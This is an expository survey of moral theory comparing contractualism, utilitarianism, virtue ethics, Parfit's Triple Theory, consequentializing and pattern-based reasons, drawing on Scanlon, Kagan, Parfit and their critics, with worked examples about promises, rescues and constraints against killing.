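The word "utilitarianism" also covers claims at different levels. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon separated two of them in 1982. Normative utilitarianism is a family of doctrines about how to act, such as the view that the right act produces the largest total of well-being. Philosophical utilitarianism is the thesis that the only fundamental moral facts are facts about how well individual lives go.

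Scanlon defends a form of contractarianism he calls contractualism. On his account, an act is wrong if it violates any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. His bargainers want rules they can justify to one another, rather than trying to do as well as possible for themselves without knowing who they will be.

Scanlon agrees with Kagan that someone could be a normative utilitarian on contractualist grounds. Such a person would think that people should maximise well-being because nobody could reasonably reject a principle telling them to. But she could not also accept philosophical utilitarianism, which treats the importance of well-being as basic. Scanlon thinks that well-being matters because anyone could reasonably reject a way of arguing that gave their own well-being no weight. If he is right, some moral facts are more fundamental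 than the ones about well-being.

Kagan allows one foundational theory to support another. A contract can support rule consequentialism in this way, because a rule consequentialist need not claim that her theory is the deepest one. But a contract cannot support philosophical utilitarianism, because philosophical utilitarians hold that well-being is the deepest foundation of morality, and basing its moral importance on an agreement would mean giving up that view.

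The two accounts also differ about moral motivation. If Maria goes to the food bank because she believes it is the right thing to do, a philosophical utilitarian would say that her motive is a kind of sympathy, extended equally to everyone. Scanlon would say that she wants to be able to justify herself to other people, including the friend she left with the boxes. A contractualist and a philosophical utilitarian might therefore agree that she did the right thing but disagree about why a decent person would care about doing it.

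This disagreement matters because it bears on why people become utilitarians. Well-being plainly matters, and many people find it hard to see how anything else could matter independently of it. Scanlon thinks this thought explains much of the influence of utilitarian principles. Kagan likewise remarks that the classical consequentialists often defended their view of the factors by appealing to foundational consequentialism. If a utilitarian of this sort becomes a contractualist, she can consistently keep her view of the factors, but she loses her original reason for holding it and has to show that the contract supports it.

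Scanlon doubts that she could. His bargainers assess principles, but they could assess characters in a similar way. The society of maximizers averages 78 units but lets a few people fall to 5. Those few have a strong complaint, because their lives are very bad and would go much better among the promise-keepers, where nobody falls below 40. Others can answer the complaint only by pointing to what they would lose. A small gain in the average does not answer it, especially if the gain consists of slight benefits to many people.

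Scanlon does not always side with the worst off. He thinks their complaint is weaker if their lives are not so bad to begin with, or if other people would have to give up a lot to improve them slightly. His bargainers therefore need to know more about the two societies than the average or the lowest figure. To keep all three theories with such bargainers, someone would have to show that nobody could reasonably complain about living among maximizers.

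### Whether it is enough for the shared claims to agree

Kagan could reply that neither the virtue ethicists nor Scanlon has undermined his argument. He attributes to virtue theorists only what they have in common "as a class", and Slote's theory of motives and a eudaimonist's theory of flourishing go beyond that. Similarly, philosophical utilitarianism is an additional belief many utilitarians hold, and Kagan never claimed that contractarians could accept it.

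The reply works well for utilitarianism. Scanlon draws the same distinction as Kagan, and he also thinks that a person can be a normative utilitarian without accepting the deeper thesis. Textbooks usually introduce utilitarianism as a view about which acts are right. A reader who takes it that way can become a contractarian without giving it up, though she may have to give it up once she works out what the bargainers would choose.

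Kagan's appeal to what a class of theories shares works less well with virtue theory. Griffin (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Environs*, finds "quite a variety of positions" among contemporary virtue ethicists. This might seem to favour Kagan, because the more they differ, the less they can all share, and perhaps only the priority of character is left. But Hursthouse and Pettigrove also mean to describe what virtue ethicists have in common, and their description includes the explanatory claim that Kagan leaves out. Kawall notes that philosophers dispute what a theory must claim to count as virtue ethics. Kagan therefore can't settle the matter by appealing to what virtue theories share, since the two sides disagree about what that is.

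Kagan's description may have been fairer when he wrote it, several years before Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) and Slote's *Morals from Motives* (2001). But Watson's essay was already in print, so the idea that virtue might explain other moral notions was not new.

Someone who accepts only the shared claims may not gain much. A voter could support the aims of three political parties, one founded to cut taxes, one to reform elections and one to protect the countryside. She would still have to choose between them on election day, and their programmes might conflict over schools, housing and the army. Similarly, Kagan's reader can accept one defining claim from each chapter of the textbook, but most of the textbook presents fuller theories that conflict.

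The conflict in the promise-keepers example, by contrast, arises from only the three claims that Kagan identifies, the bargainers' aims and some assumptions about how people behave. Restricting each of these fuller theories to its shared claim therefore does not remove the conflict. To hold all three claims, a person has to argue that the best character for people to have includes a willingness to break one's word for a single unit of welfare, which few virtue theorists would want to defend.

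## Parfit's argument that three theories converge

Kagan tried to reconcile ethical theories by showing that they answer different questions. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that the best versions of three theories give the same answer to the question of which principles people ought to follow. He made the case in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011. He wrote that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides" (quoted in Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*).

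Parfit cared about agreement because he thought disagreement threatened the idea of moral truth. If thoughtful people hold conflicting views about the nature of morality, and none has reason to think she is more likely than the others to be right, each should doubt her own view and may start to doubt that anyone could be right. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, reads Parfit's convergence argument as a defence of moral realism against this worry. Chappell thinks agreement would not help much, because there would still be coherent alternative moralities that nobody happened to hold, and a realist would have no better answer to them than before.

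### The three formulas

According to Parfit's Kantian formula, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Under his contractualist formula, which comes from Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists say that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, which Parfit calls the "optimific" principles. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'* that in theories of this kind, a procedure selects certain principles, which then make acts right or wrong.

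Parfit's Kantian formula differs from anything Kant wrote. Kant asked whether a person could will her maxim as a universal law. That test would condemn giving more to charity than the average person, which isn't wrong even though not everyone can do it. Parfit therefore asks whether she could rationally will that everyone *believe* acts like hers to be permissible. He also drops the reference to maxims, because a person can act on a bad maxim without acting wrongly, as when an egoist rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward.

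That still leaves the problem of a man who can save his own life only by murdering someone. He might rationally will that everyone believe such murders permissible, since he would otherwise die, but his victim could not rationally will this. Parfit therefore takes up a suggestion of Scanlon's and asks what *everyone* could rationally will.

Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts that this view is Kant's. Parfit relies on a passage in which Kant says that the victim of a lying promise cannot possibly "agree to" being treated that way. The German verb is *einstimmen*, which according to Rosen means agreeing as two watches agree, and Kant had another word available for consent. Simon Kirchin complained more generally that Parfit had discarded too much of the theories he was reconciling. Parfit answered in *Responses* (2017) that people jettison a ship's cargo to save the passengers.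 Many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the formula of universal law could not be made to work, and he thought that his revisions saved it. If Rosen is right, fewer Kantians will recognise the result as their own view, but this does not affect the argument from the revised formula.

The formula also differs from the contracts described earlier. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, the lectures from which the book grew, Parfit (2004) rejects a contract based on bargaining because people who could manage well without morality could hold out for principles that favoured them. He also rejects Rawls's version of the veil of ignorance, in which the choosers know nothing about the probabilities. Parfit argues that they would be just as impartial if they assumed, as Harsanyi does, an equal chance of being anyone, so Rawls cannot use impartiality to rule out that assumption. Like Harsanyi, Parfit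 also thinks that maximin gives unacceptable results.

In his own thought experiment, Parfit asks of each person separately whether she would have sufficient reason to choose that everyone accept a given set of principles, if the choice were hers. Each person knows who she herself is, and nobody bargains.

### From rational choice to the best results

The convergence argument then runs as follows:

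1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. A person can rationally choose whatever she has sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles.
4. For any other set of principles, at least one person lacks sufficient reason to choose it.
5. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.
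6. Since these are the only principles that everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them.

Parfit's conclusion, the Triple Theory, is that an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that is optimific, that belongs to the only set of principles everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

A person has sufficient reason for a choice if no stronger reasons count against it, so she can have sufficient reason for each of two incompatible choices. Her reasons include impartial ones, which everyone has regardless of their own position, and reasons to care about herself and the people close to her. Parfit thinks that facts about suffering and death give everyone such reasons, whatever they want. If reasons came only from desires, someone who cared nothing for strangers, even after informed reflection, might have no reason to choose principles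 that benefit them, and the third premise would fail.

### One person on a rock

The third premise is hardest to defend when the optimific principles are very bad for somebody. Suppose that Anna is clinging to a rock in a rising tide, five strangers are clinging to another, and a lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. Rescuers could follow a principle that requires saving the larger group, or a rival principle that requires tossing a coin, which gives everybody a half chance. Suppose for now that nobody will ever face another such rescue. On Parfit's view of reasons, the people involved could rationally choose as follows.

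| Who is choosing | "Save the larger group" | "Toss a coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes, because it saves five people | Yes, because it gives her a half chance of living |
| One of the five | Yes | No, because it is worse for her and saves fewer people on average |
| Someone safe on the shore | Yes | No, because it saves fewer people on average |

Saving the larger group is the only principle that everyone could choose. Flipping a coin fails because the five have both self-interested and impartial reasons against it. Someone who thought equal chances were valuable in themselves might dispute that, but the case at least illustrates how there can still be only one principle that everyone could choose when a choice is merely permissible for Anna.

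An egoist would deny that Anna could rationally choose to drown. Parfit had answered egoists in 1984 with the example of someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people. This person knows all the facts, is thinking clearly, and is doing what he most wants to do, so it is hard to see what is irrational about his choice. Parfit also doesn't have to say that Anna would be irrational to prefer the coin. Parfit (2016) argues in *Conflicting reasons* that comparisons between self-interested and impartial reasons are imprecise, and that people often have sufficient reason to do what is better for themselves but worse overall.

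If Anna were on the shore and her young son on the rock, it would be much less clear that she could rationally choose a principle that lets him drown. Chappell asks whether a parent's reasons to protect her child are really optional in this way, and reports two answers from Parfit.

The first is that Anna is choosing principles for everyone, at all times. If there will be a million rescues like this one, tossing a coin will save three people on average each time instead of five, so about two million more people will die. That is a great loss of life for the sake of giving her son a half chance. But this answer depends on there being so many other rescues. If the universe lasted only for an afternoon, Anna might have decisive reason to choose the coin. Chappell finds it odd that the permissibility of sacrificing her child to save five people should depend on whether unrelated future generations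 will exist.

Parfit's other answer is to use a veil of ignorance when people could not otherwise agree. If Anna did not know whose mother she was, she would choose to save the larger group. Chappell sees no justification for forcing her to be impartial if her partiality is rational. Using the veil also gives up the argument's distinctive claim that people could choose the optimific principles knowing exactly who they were. In these cases Parfit would be relying on something close to Harsanyi's contract.

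The premise therefore looks plausible when Anna's own life is at stake. If her son's life is at stake instead, the premise holds only if the principle applies very widely or she is made to forget that he is her son.

### Leaving wrongness out of the choice

The five have no reason to choose the coin, but the optimific principles have other rivals. Suppose that a surgeon can save one person's life only by destroying another person's leg. Parfit compares two principles that apply to this case. One forbids imposing such an injury as a means of helping others. The other permits imposing a burden on someone when nothing else will save another person from a much greater burden. Many people find the prohibition more intuitive, so Parfit needs to explain why it isn't a principle that everyone could rationally choose.

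Chappell argues that the more permissive Parfit is about what people can rationally choose, the easier it is to show that everyone could choose the optimific principles, but the harder it is to show that these are the only principles everyone could choose.

Parfit's solution is to bar people from appealing to their beliefs about which acts are wrong when they ask which principles everyone could rationally choose. Otherwise the argument would be circular. Acts would be wrong because nobody could rationally choose principles that permit them, and nobody could rationally choose those principles because the acts are wrong. Under this restriction, a defender of the prohibition has to argue that losing a leg is worse than losing a life, which is obviously false.

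The philosopher Michael Otsuka thought that she had more to say. Her belief that it is wrong to harm someone as a means might alert her to a reason that already existed and is distinct from the act's wrongness. Parfit disagreed. In his example *Bridge*, you can stop a runaway train from killing five people only by dropping someone through a trapdoor into its path. Parfit suggests that the fact that you would be killing him as a means may give you a decisive reason not to do it only *because* it makes the act wrong. Without the wrongness, the case would be like one in which you turn the train into a tunnel where it will kill one person instead of five, which many people think permissible.

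This is hard to test, since people who are sure that the act in *Bridge* is wrong have trouble imagining that it isn't. Parfit's remaining argument is that it seems incredible that the causal structure of a rescue, apart from any wrongness, could matter more than people's lives. Chappell has some sympathy with this but admits it is "more of a table-thump than an argument".

Otsuka also noted that the conclusion could be true but uninteresting. Parfit calls an outcome best if everyone would have most reason to want it from an impartial point of view. Some deontologists think everyone has impartial reason to want innocent people not to be killed as a means, whatever else is at stake. If they are right, the "optimific" principles might include an absolute ban on such killing, and rule consequentialism would be consequentialist in little more than name.

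The restriction does not remove promises or constraints from the final list. McNaughton and Rawling asked why people choosing principles could not count the fact that an act breaks a promise. Parfit replied that they can, if they do not rely on the act being wrong. They might choose a principle of keeping promises because people need to cooperate and to know what others will do. Maria's promise would then matter in its own right when she decides about Saturday. Parfit left open which constraints the formula supports.

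### What Scanlon would have to give up

Even if Anna could rationally choose to let the lifeboat go to the larger group, she might still be able to reasonably object. People who are permitted to give up their lives for others are usually also permitted to refuse. On Scanlon's view, whether her refusal is reasonable depends on how her complaint compares with other people's.

Scanlon allows only complaints made on behalf of single individuals. Anna's complaint against saving the larger group is that she loses a 50% chance of living. Each of the five can make the same complaint against flipping a coin, so none has a stronger complaint than hers. Parfit wants to let the five add their complaints together, which would make the argument for saving them much easier. In his example, doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. No member of the thousand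 would lose as much as the one person would, but Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured him, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

Parfit also wants Scanlon to accept some complaints that are not about burdens on anybody. Suppose an energy policy will greatly lower the quality of life in later centuries, but will also change who is born. The people who live then will have no complaint on their own behalf, because they would not have existed under a better policy. Parfit thinks that making things go much worse should be enough reason to reject the policy.

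Kirchin objected that Parfit was discarding familiar parts of moral thought. Parfit replied that most people already think numbers matter, so it was Scanlon who had discarded something. He may be right, but he is asking some contractualists to give up what attracted them to the theory, which is that it doesn't let small benefits to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one.

Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, argues that the convergence is weaker evidence of moral truth than it would be if three independent theories had turned out to match. Parfit tests theories partly by their fit with people's intuitions about which acts are wrong. If philosophers keep revising three theories to fit the same intuitions, it is no surprise that the revised versions have very similar implications.

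The second volume includes commentaries by four philosophers, listed by The New York Review of Books as Scanlon, Susan Wolf, Barbara Herman and Allen Wood. Wolf objected that Parfit's interest in what people could rationally consent to leaves out the importance of their actual consent. Parfit answered that many acts are wrong because the people affected do not consent, even if they rationally could, and proposed a principle giving everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

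Wood distrusted imaginary cases like *Bridge* because he thought they lead people to assume that value belongs chiefly to states of affairs. Parfit pointed out that Foot, Quinn and others had mostly used such cases to argue against consequentialism.

### Why follow a rule when breaking it does more good?

Crisp finds none of the three parts of the Triple Theory especially plausible. He thinks the reasons for an act are linked much more directly to the well-being it produces. The Triple Theory might still pick out the right acts, but only because following its principles happened to maximise well-being. If Maria could do slightly more good at the food bank, it is hard to see why she should care what principle everyone could have chosen.

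Parfit granted that it is "in itself very plausible" that all that ultimately matters is how well things go, and that if so, it could hardly be wrong to do what we knew would make things go best. He therefore preferred to base rule consequentialism on the Kantian formula. But Chappell observes that Parfit never explicitly rejected the claim about what ultimately matters. His argument may therefore be best read as conditional: someone who rejects that claim and is drawn to a Kantian or contractualist view should end up with the Triple Theory. In *Responses*, too, Parfit says that there are strong reasons to accept the theory, but not that people ought to accept it.

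Douglas Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that people sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires. In his example, a climate disaster can be averted only if nearly everyone makes large sacrifices, and nobody is going to make them. The best rules for everyone to follow would require the sacrifices, so rule consequentialism would require each person to give up a great deal without averting the disaster.

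Parfit answered with a conditional rule that people should follow the ideal rules unless others have not, in which case they should do whatever would then be best. Everyone has followed this rule if they all make the sacrifices and avert the disaster, but also if nobody makes them, because a lone sacrifice would achieve nothing.

But a much worse rule passes the same test: follow the ideal rules unless somebody else has broken them, in which case do as you like. This rule would work perfectly if everyone followed the ideal rules, but in the real world somebody has always broken them. Parfit therefore proposed judging rules by what would happen if various numbers of people followed or accepted them, not only if everyone did. He did not try to decide which version of this test was best. That leaves the consequentialist part of the Triple Theory unfinished, since the best rules could differ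 from one version to another.

### Three devices for choosing rules

In Kagan's classification, rational choice by everyone, reasonable rejection and good results are competing foundational devices. Parfit applies all three to the same focal point, rules, so his Triple Theory is an agreement among theories on the same level. Kagan instead reconciles theories by assigning them to different levels.

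To reconcile the theories, Kagan has to show that utilitarians, contractarians and virtue theorists are making claims about different things, which he can do without revising any of the theories. Parfit instead has to show that his three devices select the same principles, which is why he spends so long revising the devices. He does not object to Kagan's kind of argument, and tells Kirchin that *different* theories might all be true and only *conflicting* ones cannot.

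Hooker notes that although the three theories agree about the rules, they still disagree about the basic principle that justifies them. Parfit leaned towards the Kantian answer. He wrote that the fundamental belief is that people ought to follow principles that everyone could rationally will, rather than a belief about what ultimately matters. On that reading, the Triple Theory looks like one of Kagan's layered foundations, with rule consequentialism resting on a Kantian contract.

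Parfit's argument also doesn't support the particular combination that Kagan had in mind. Parfit includes only one member of Kagan's trio, contractarianism, and only in a form without bargaining. He leaves out virtue ethicists and contractarians such as David Gauthier, who treat morality as a bargain for mutual advantage. Hooker would like to add virtue ethics and the common-sense morality of separate duties that Ross described, and he calls the result the "Quintuple Theory". He argues that if theories can join while disagreeing about foundations, a view that is agnostic about foundations should be able to join too.

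The most important omission is act consequentialism, which includes the utilitarianism of most textbooks. It can conflict with the Triple Theory about Maria's promise, just as it does with rule consequentialism. Crisp says act consequentialism has been much more popular among consequentialists than the version Parfit chose. He thinks Hare's and Cummiskey's attempts to reach act consequentialism from Kantian premises are a more promising route to consensus.

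Parfit returned to the theory in his third volume, published in 2017. Hooker explains that Parfit considered a version in which some acts, such as breaking promises, are bad in themselves and count among the bad results. If breaking her promise is worth minus two units, Maria should help her friend after all. But under this version, each person should still minimise the total amount of bad action. Suppose several other parents would have no opportunity to help their children if a father helped his own. If it is good in itself for parents to help their children, he may have to let his own down. Hooker thinks most people would reject this because they believe a parent has a special duty to his own children.

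In the end, Parfit preferred rule consequentialism. One reason was its treatment of cases like pollution, in which each person's contribution may harm nobody perceptibly but the combined effect is terrible. He thought the best explanation of why each contribution is wrong is that the optimific rules forbid it. Another reason was that most people's lives would go worse if everyone were a pure act consequentialist, since people who cared equally about everyone would not strongly love anyone. An act consequentialist can accept this and still think her theory is true, as Parfit had argued in 1984.

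## Whether theories with the same verdicts still compete as explanations

Parfit argued that three theories, suitably revised, select the same rules but differ on why people should follow them. Other philosophers claim, more ambitiously, that they can rewrite almost any moral theory as a version of consequentialism without changing any of its verdicts. They call this "consequentializing" the theory. If they are right, the deontologist who tells Maria to keep her promise has a consequentialist counterpart who agrees with him about her case and every other. It is then unclear whether the two still disagree about anything.

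### Building a ranking to match the verdicts

In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen divides every consequentialist theory into three parts: a set of options, a ranking of those options by how good their consequences are, and a rule that turns the ranking into verdicts, such as "only the top option is right". Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by pleasure and pain, but the structure allows other rankings. A philosopher consequentializes a theory by building into the ranking whatever the theory's defenders think makes acts right or wrong.

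The first step is to count an act among its own consequences. If Maria goes to the food bank, one result is that her friend is disappointed, and another is that she has broken a promise. Suikkanen calls the second a constitutive consequence, because the act consists in it rather than causing it. A philosopher can assign such consequences any degree of badness. If a broken promise is bad enough in itself, as in one version of consequentialism that Parfit considered, Maria gets the best result by helping her friend. The method works just as well for odd moral views. Someone who thinks it is wrong to type thank-you notes can say that a typed note makes the world much worse.

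Constraints are harder to copy. Suppose two gunmen are each about to kill a different innocent person, and Clara can stop them only by killing a third innocent person herself. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing, with a threshold above two lives, will say she must not do it. Ranking killings as worse does not produce this verdict, because two killings will occur if she refrains and only one if she acts.

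The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on who is choosing. An impartial observer might count every killing as −10. Relative to Clara, a killing by someone else also counts as −10, but one she commits counts as −30. The outcome in which she kills one person then ranks below the one in which the gunmen kill two.

A reader replying to a post by Portmore raised another case in which this still gives the wrong verdict. Suppose that Clara learns from an oracle that she will murder two people next year unless she murders one today. If all her own killings count as −30, she should kill the one person today. Most deontologists would forbid this too. The ranking therefore has to depend on the time as well as the person, so that only a killing that Clara commits now counts as −30.

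| Standpoint of the ranking | Clara kills one now | Others kill two | Clara kills two later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Clara's | −30 | −20 | −60 |
| Clara's at this moment | −30 | −20 | −20 |

Under the last ranking, Clara gets the better outcome by refraining in both cases. The figures also set a threshold, since she should kill one person if refraining would lead to four killings. An absolutist could assign an infinite penalty to killing now.

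Other parts of common-sense morality need other adjustments. For example, a consequentialist can allow options by changing the rule for verdicts so that an act is right if its results are good enough.

### Why anyone would want the copy

In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Hurley traces much of consequentialism's appeal to the idea that it is always permissible to do what has the best outcome. Deontologists seem forced to reject this idea, because they forbid Clara to prevent the worse outcome. A deontologist whose theory has been consequentialized can accept it, because the outcome in which Clara refrains is better relative to Clara.

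The method also protects consequentialism from counterexamples. In H. J. McCloskey's well-known example, a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot only by handing an innocent man to a mob. Classical utilitarians have to say he should do it. But a consequentialist who thinks punishing the innocent makes an outcome far worse can say the sheriff should not. As Suikkanen points out, the example then counts against one version of consequentialism but not against consequentialism in general.

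The philosopher Jamie Dreier, a leading defender of the project, has the less partisan hope that translating a theory into a ranking and a rule will help philosophers see more clearly what its defenders are committed to. The table translates the constraint against killing in this way. Someone who accepts the constraint in both of Clara's cases must care about when Clara kills as well as whether she is the one who kills, which is easy to overlook when the constraint is stated simply as "do not kill".

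Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, argues that a theory can be both deontological and consequentialist. His example is a view he calls "Kantsequentialism", which combines two claims:

1. What makes an act right is that no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.
2. Because persons are ends in themselves and everyone owes them respect, an agent ought to rank the outcome of treating someone as a mere means below the outcome of refraining.

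It follows that Clara acts rightly by refraining, ultimately because she owes respect to the person she would have killed. Portmore calls the view consequentialist because of the first claim and deontological because it includes a constraint based on respect for persons.

One objection is that a true consequentialist cannot explain the ranking by a duty of respect. Portmore replies with the example of William Paley, who held that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to maximise utility because he is perfectly good. Paley's ultimate explanation is God's goodness, but his theory still bases rightness on God's will. Portmore concludes that philosophers should classify theories by what they take to make acts right, not by the deeper explanation.

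This resembles Kagan's distinction between factors and foundations, where respect for persons is the foundation. But Portmore's claim about what makes acts right isn't factoral consequentialism as Kagan understands it. Portmore lets the ranking depend on what Clara ought to prefer, whereas a factoral consequentialist asks how good the results are and tells her to kill one person to save two. Portmore has therefore shown that deontology is compatible with consequentialism in a wide sense, but Clara's deontologist and utilitarian advisers still contradict each other.

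### Limits of the method

Portmore and Dreier claim only that every *plausible* non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Hurley notes that Campbell Brown has challenged strong versions of this claim in the 2011 paper "Consequentialize This".

One difficulty arises because a ranking is supposed to stay the same when new options appear. Suppose two people are now in the water, which is so rough that the rower may stay on shore. If his boat has room for only one of them, he may stay or save one. If it has room for both, and taking the second adds no risk, he may stay or save both, but many people would think it wrong to save only one. Suppose also that an act is right only if no alternative ranks higher. Then staying must rank equal to saving one person when the boat is small but higher when it is large, so no fixed ranking fits both cases.

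A consequentializer can reply that saving one person is a different outcome when the rower has the larger boat, because he then abandons someone he could have saved. This restores consistency, but the outcome now includes facts about what else he could have done. If a philosopher may describe outcomes as finely as he likes, he can match almost any list of verdicts, however arbitrary, and we learn little from his success about the theory he is copying.

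The meaning of the ranking is also a problem. The outcome in which Clara refrains is worse overall, and it may be worse for her too, if one of the victims is her friend, say. Yet it has to be better "relative to" her. The philosopher Mark Schroeder complained that he understood "good" and "good for" but not this third idea. According to Suikkanen, Portmore answered that an outcome is good relative to someone if it is fitting for her to value it. An uninvolved spectator can fittingly prefer one killing to two, but it is not fitting for Clara to value an outcome in which she is the killer. But if valuing that outcome is unfitting only because the killing would be wrong, the ranking can't also explain why the killing is wrong.

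Hurley makes a similar objection. He imagines someone who first decides which acts are right, then ranks their outcomes to match, and then says that people should bring about the highest-ranked outcome. The claim is true, but the ranking is an explanatory "fifth wheel". The −30 in the table has the same problem, since its only support is the verdict it was meant to produce. Portmore's Kantian version does better because he derives the ranking from respect for persons. But if respect explains why Clara ought to prefer the outcome in which she refrains, it is hard to see why it could not directly explain why she ought to refrain.

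A reader who replied to Portmore used Ross's view of promises as an example. Ross would say that Maria should help her friend because she promised. Her promise is a fact about the situation she is already in, not an outcome she might promote. The reader concluded that Kantsequentialism only mimics deontology. Portmore answered that he did not understand well the contrast between fitting a situation and promoting an outcome.

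### The same trick with other theories

Hurley shows that the rewriting also works in the other direction. One can "deontologize" a consequentialist theory by treating whatever makes outcomes better or worse as a reason that makes *actions* better or worse. People then ought to perform the best action, the one that good reasons decisively support. An egoist can say that all good reasons concern one's own benefit, and a utilitarian can say that they all concern well-being. Maria's utilitarian friend will still send her to the food bank, but he will now say that going there is the best action because the strongest reasons support it.

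If consequentializing the constraint against killing proved that deontologists were really consequentialists, then restating utilitarianism in terms of reasons would prove that utilitarians were really deontologists. Hurley thinks neither conclusion follows. Someone who believes that only well-being counts does not move closer to Ross's view by restating her belief in terms of reasons.

Hurley also uses the second framework to explain why consequentializing seemed so attractive. The idea that it is always permissible to do what is best is ambiguous, because "best" can describe an outcome or an action. A deontologist can say that the best thing Clara can do is refrain, even though refraining leads to a worse outcome. Deontologists can therefore accept the idea without any special ranking of outcomes. Hurley admits that this gives "best" a very thin meaning, but he counts this as an advantage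 because consequentialists and deontologists can both accept the idea before they start arguing about which reasons are good.

Suikkanen argues that contractualism is just as flexible. Scanlon's contractualists rank principles by how strongly individuals can object to them, so a philosopher can match other theories' verdicts by changing what counts as a burden. If receiving a typed thank-you note is a serious burden, people can reasonably reject a principle that allows typed notes.

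Similarly, a contractualist can reach either verdict in Clara's case by giving more or less weight to the burden of having to kill someone. If the only burdens are the deaths of innocent people, and numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, people could reasonably reject a principle that forbids Clara to kill one person to save two. But if having to kill someone is itself a heavy burden, Clara could reasonably reject a principle that requires her to do it.

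Suikkanen argues that if there is a correct set of verdicts about every possible act, some version of consequentialism and some version of contractualism will both match it. He thinks that neither can then be truer than the other, and that there is no meaningful general question of which ethical theory is correct. In his view, philosophers should instead choose whichever framework is more useful for the problem at hand. For climate change, which involves billions of people and many uncertain harms, he suggests comparing theories of value. The question of which promises people must keep affects only a few people, so it may help more to compare those people's reasons for rejecting different principles.

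Theories with the same verdicts stop being rivals only if they claim nothing beyond those verdicts. Suppose two accountants find the same sum missing from a company's books every month. One thinks an employee is stealing it, and the other thinks the software is rounding badly. Their figures agree, but they can't both be right about the cause. A consequentialist and a contractualist can likewise agree that an act is wrong but disagree about what makes it wrong.

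This reply can draw on Suikkanen's discussion of the objection that contractualism is redundant. Critics say that causing an infant pain is wrong because it hurts, and that appealing to principles nobody could reasonably reject adds nothing. Suikkanen answers that contractualists can make several different claims. They might say only which acts are wrong. They might say that acts are wrong only because such principles forbid them. Or they might accept that pain makes the act wrong and use the principles to explain why it does. The first claim is compatible with a consequentialist theory that has the same verdicts. The second contradicts any theory on which something else makes acts wrong. The third is a claim about foundations in Kagan's sense, so it competes with other accounts of why pain counts.

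### A common structure with different verdicts

Two theories can also share a structure without agreeing in their verdicts. In *The Common Structure of Kantianism and Act-Utilitarianism*, Woodard bases his comparison on what he calls pattern-based reasons. A person has such a reason when her act would be part of a good pattern of action, whether or not it would cause the rest of the pattern. For example, a keen gardener might obey a hosepipe ban he could easily get away with breaking, because he wants to play his part in dealing with a water shortage.

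In another example, from Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, a student thinks she has a reason to vote until outcome-centred theorists tell her that a single vote makes practically no difference. If there are pattern-based reasons, she can accept this and still have a reason to vote.

According to Woodard, theories of pattern-based reasons can differ about which patterns are good, which of them give people reasons, and which reasons win in a conflict. On his account, Kantians favour patterns in which everyone acts only on principles that could be universal laws. These patterns always give people decisive reasons, even if others will not do their part. Act utilitarians recognise only the smallest pattern, a single act the agent could perform now, and favour the act that produces the most well-being.

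This explains why the two theories treat other people's wrongdoing so differently. The gunmen *could* put down their weapons, so a Kantian counts them as possible participants in a pattern that contains no killing, and Clara's part in that pattern is not to kill. A utilitarian considers only what the gunmen *would* do, and treats their intentions like a coming storm, as a fact Clara has to plan around.

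Woodard can therefore explain a constraint without saying that a killing is worse when Clara commits it. All killings can be equally bad, but her act is related to them in two ways. It would reduce their number, and it would also be incompatible with her part in the good pattern. If the second relation always takes priority, she must refrain.

He prefers this to consequentializing Kant, which requires some incredible claims about value. To reproduce an absolute ban on lying, for example, a consequentializer would have to say that my telling one lie now is far worse than your telling several later, even if the lies are otherwise alike. People who find Kant's ethics plausible may not believe this at all. A theory can therefore give the same verdicts as Kant's but be much less credible.

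Woodard compares his own way of keeping value impartial with Michael Ridge's. Ridge proposes that the worst possible outcome is a world in which everyone has a bad will, and that each person ought to minimise the chance of it. Nobody can control other people's wills, but anyone can rule out this outcome by making sure her own will is not bad. Ridge gets Kantian verdicts by changing the rule for verdicts instead of the ranking of outcomes.

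Woodard thinks the structure that Kantian and utilitarian theories share gives their supporters something definite to argue about, such as whether a pattern can give someone a reason when she knows others will not play their part. In Clara's case, the answer determines whether she may kill, so the two theories remain rivals. Woodard does not try to convert either side to the other's theory.

### Crisp's case for rivalry

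Crisp agrees with Kagan that moral philosophers ask several questions, but he thinks that the main theories still compete. He distinguishes seven questions:

- What makes actions right?
- What do we have strongest reason to do?
- What is it most rational to do?
- Which feelings, motivations or emotions are right?
- What kind of person should I be?
- What decision procedure should I use?
- What is evil, and how does it differ from mere wrongness?

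The questions of which act is right and which choice is rational can have different answers. Suppose that one of two options, A and B, will produce 100 units of good and the other none, but nobody can tell which. Option C is certain to produce 90. If A is the one that produces 100, a consequentialist can say that A is the right act and C the rational choice.

Crisp takes the main theories to be egoism, consequentialism and deontology. He reads all three as answers to the question of what our ultimate reasons for action are and how they relate to one another, which he considers equivalent to Socrates' question of how one should live. On this reading the theories are rivals, because an egoist recognises only reasons based on her own good, a consequentialist recognises only reasons to produce the best outcome, and a deontologist denies that either account is complete.

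A utilitarian and a deontologist may both tell someone to visit a friend in hospital but disagree about the ultimate reason to go. On the utilitarian's view, the friendship matters only because the visit will produce the most well-being. The deontologist might treat the friendship as a reason in itself.

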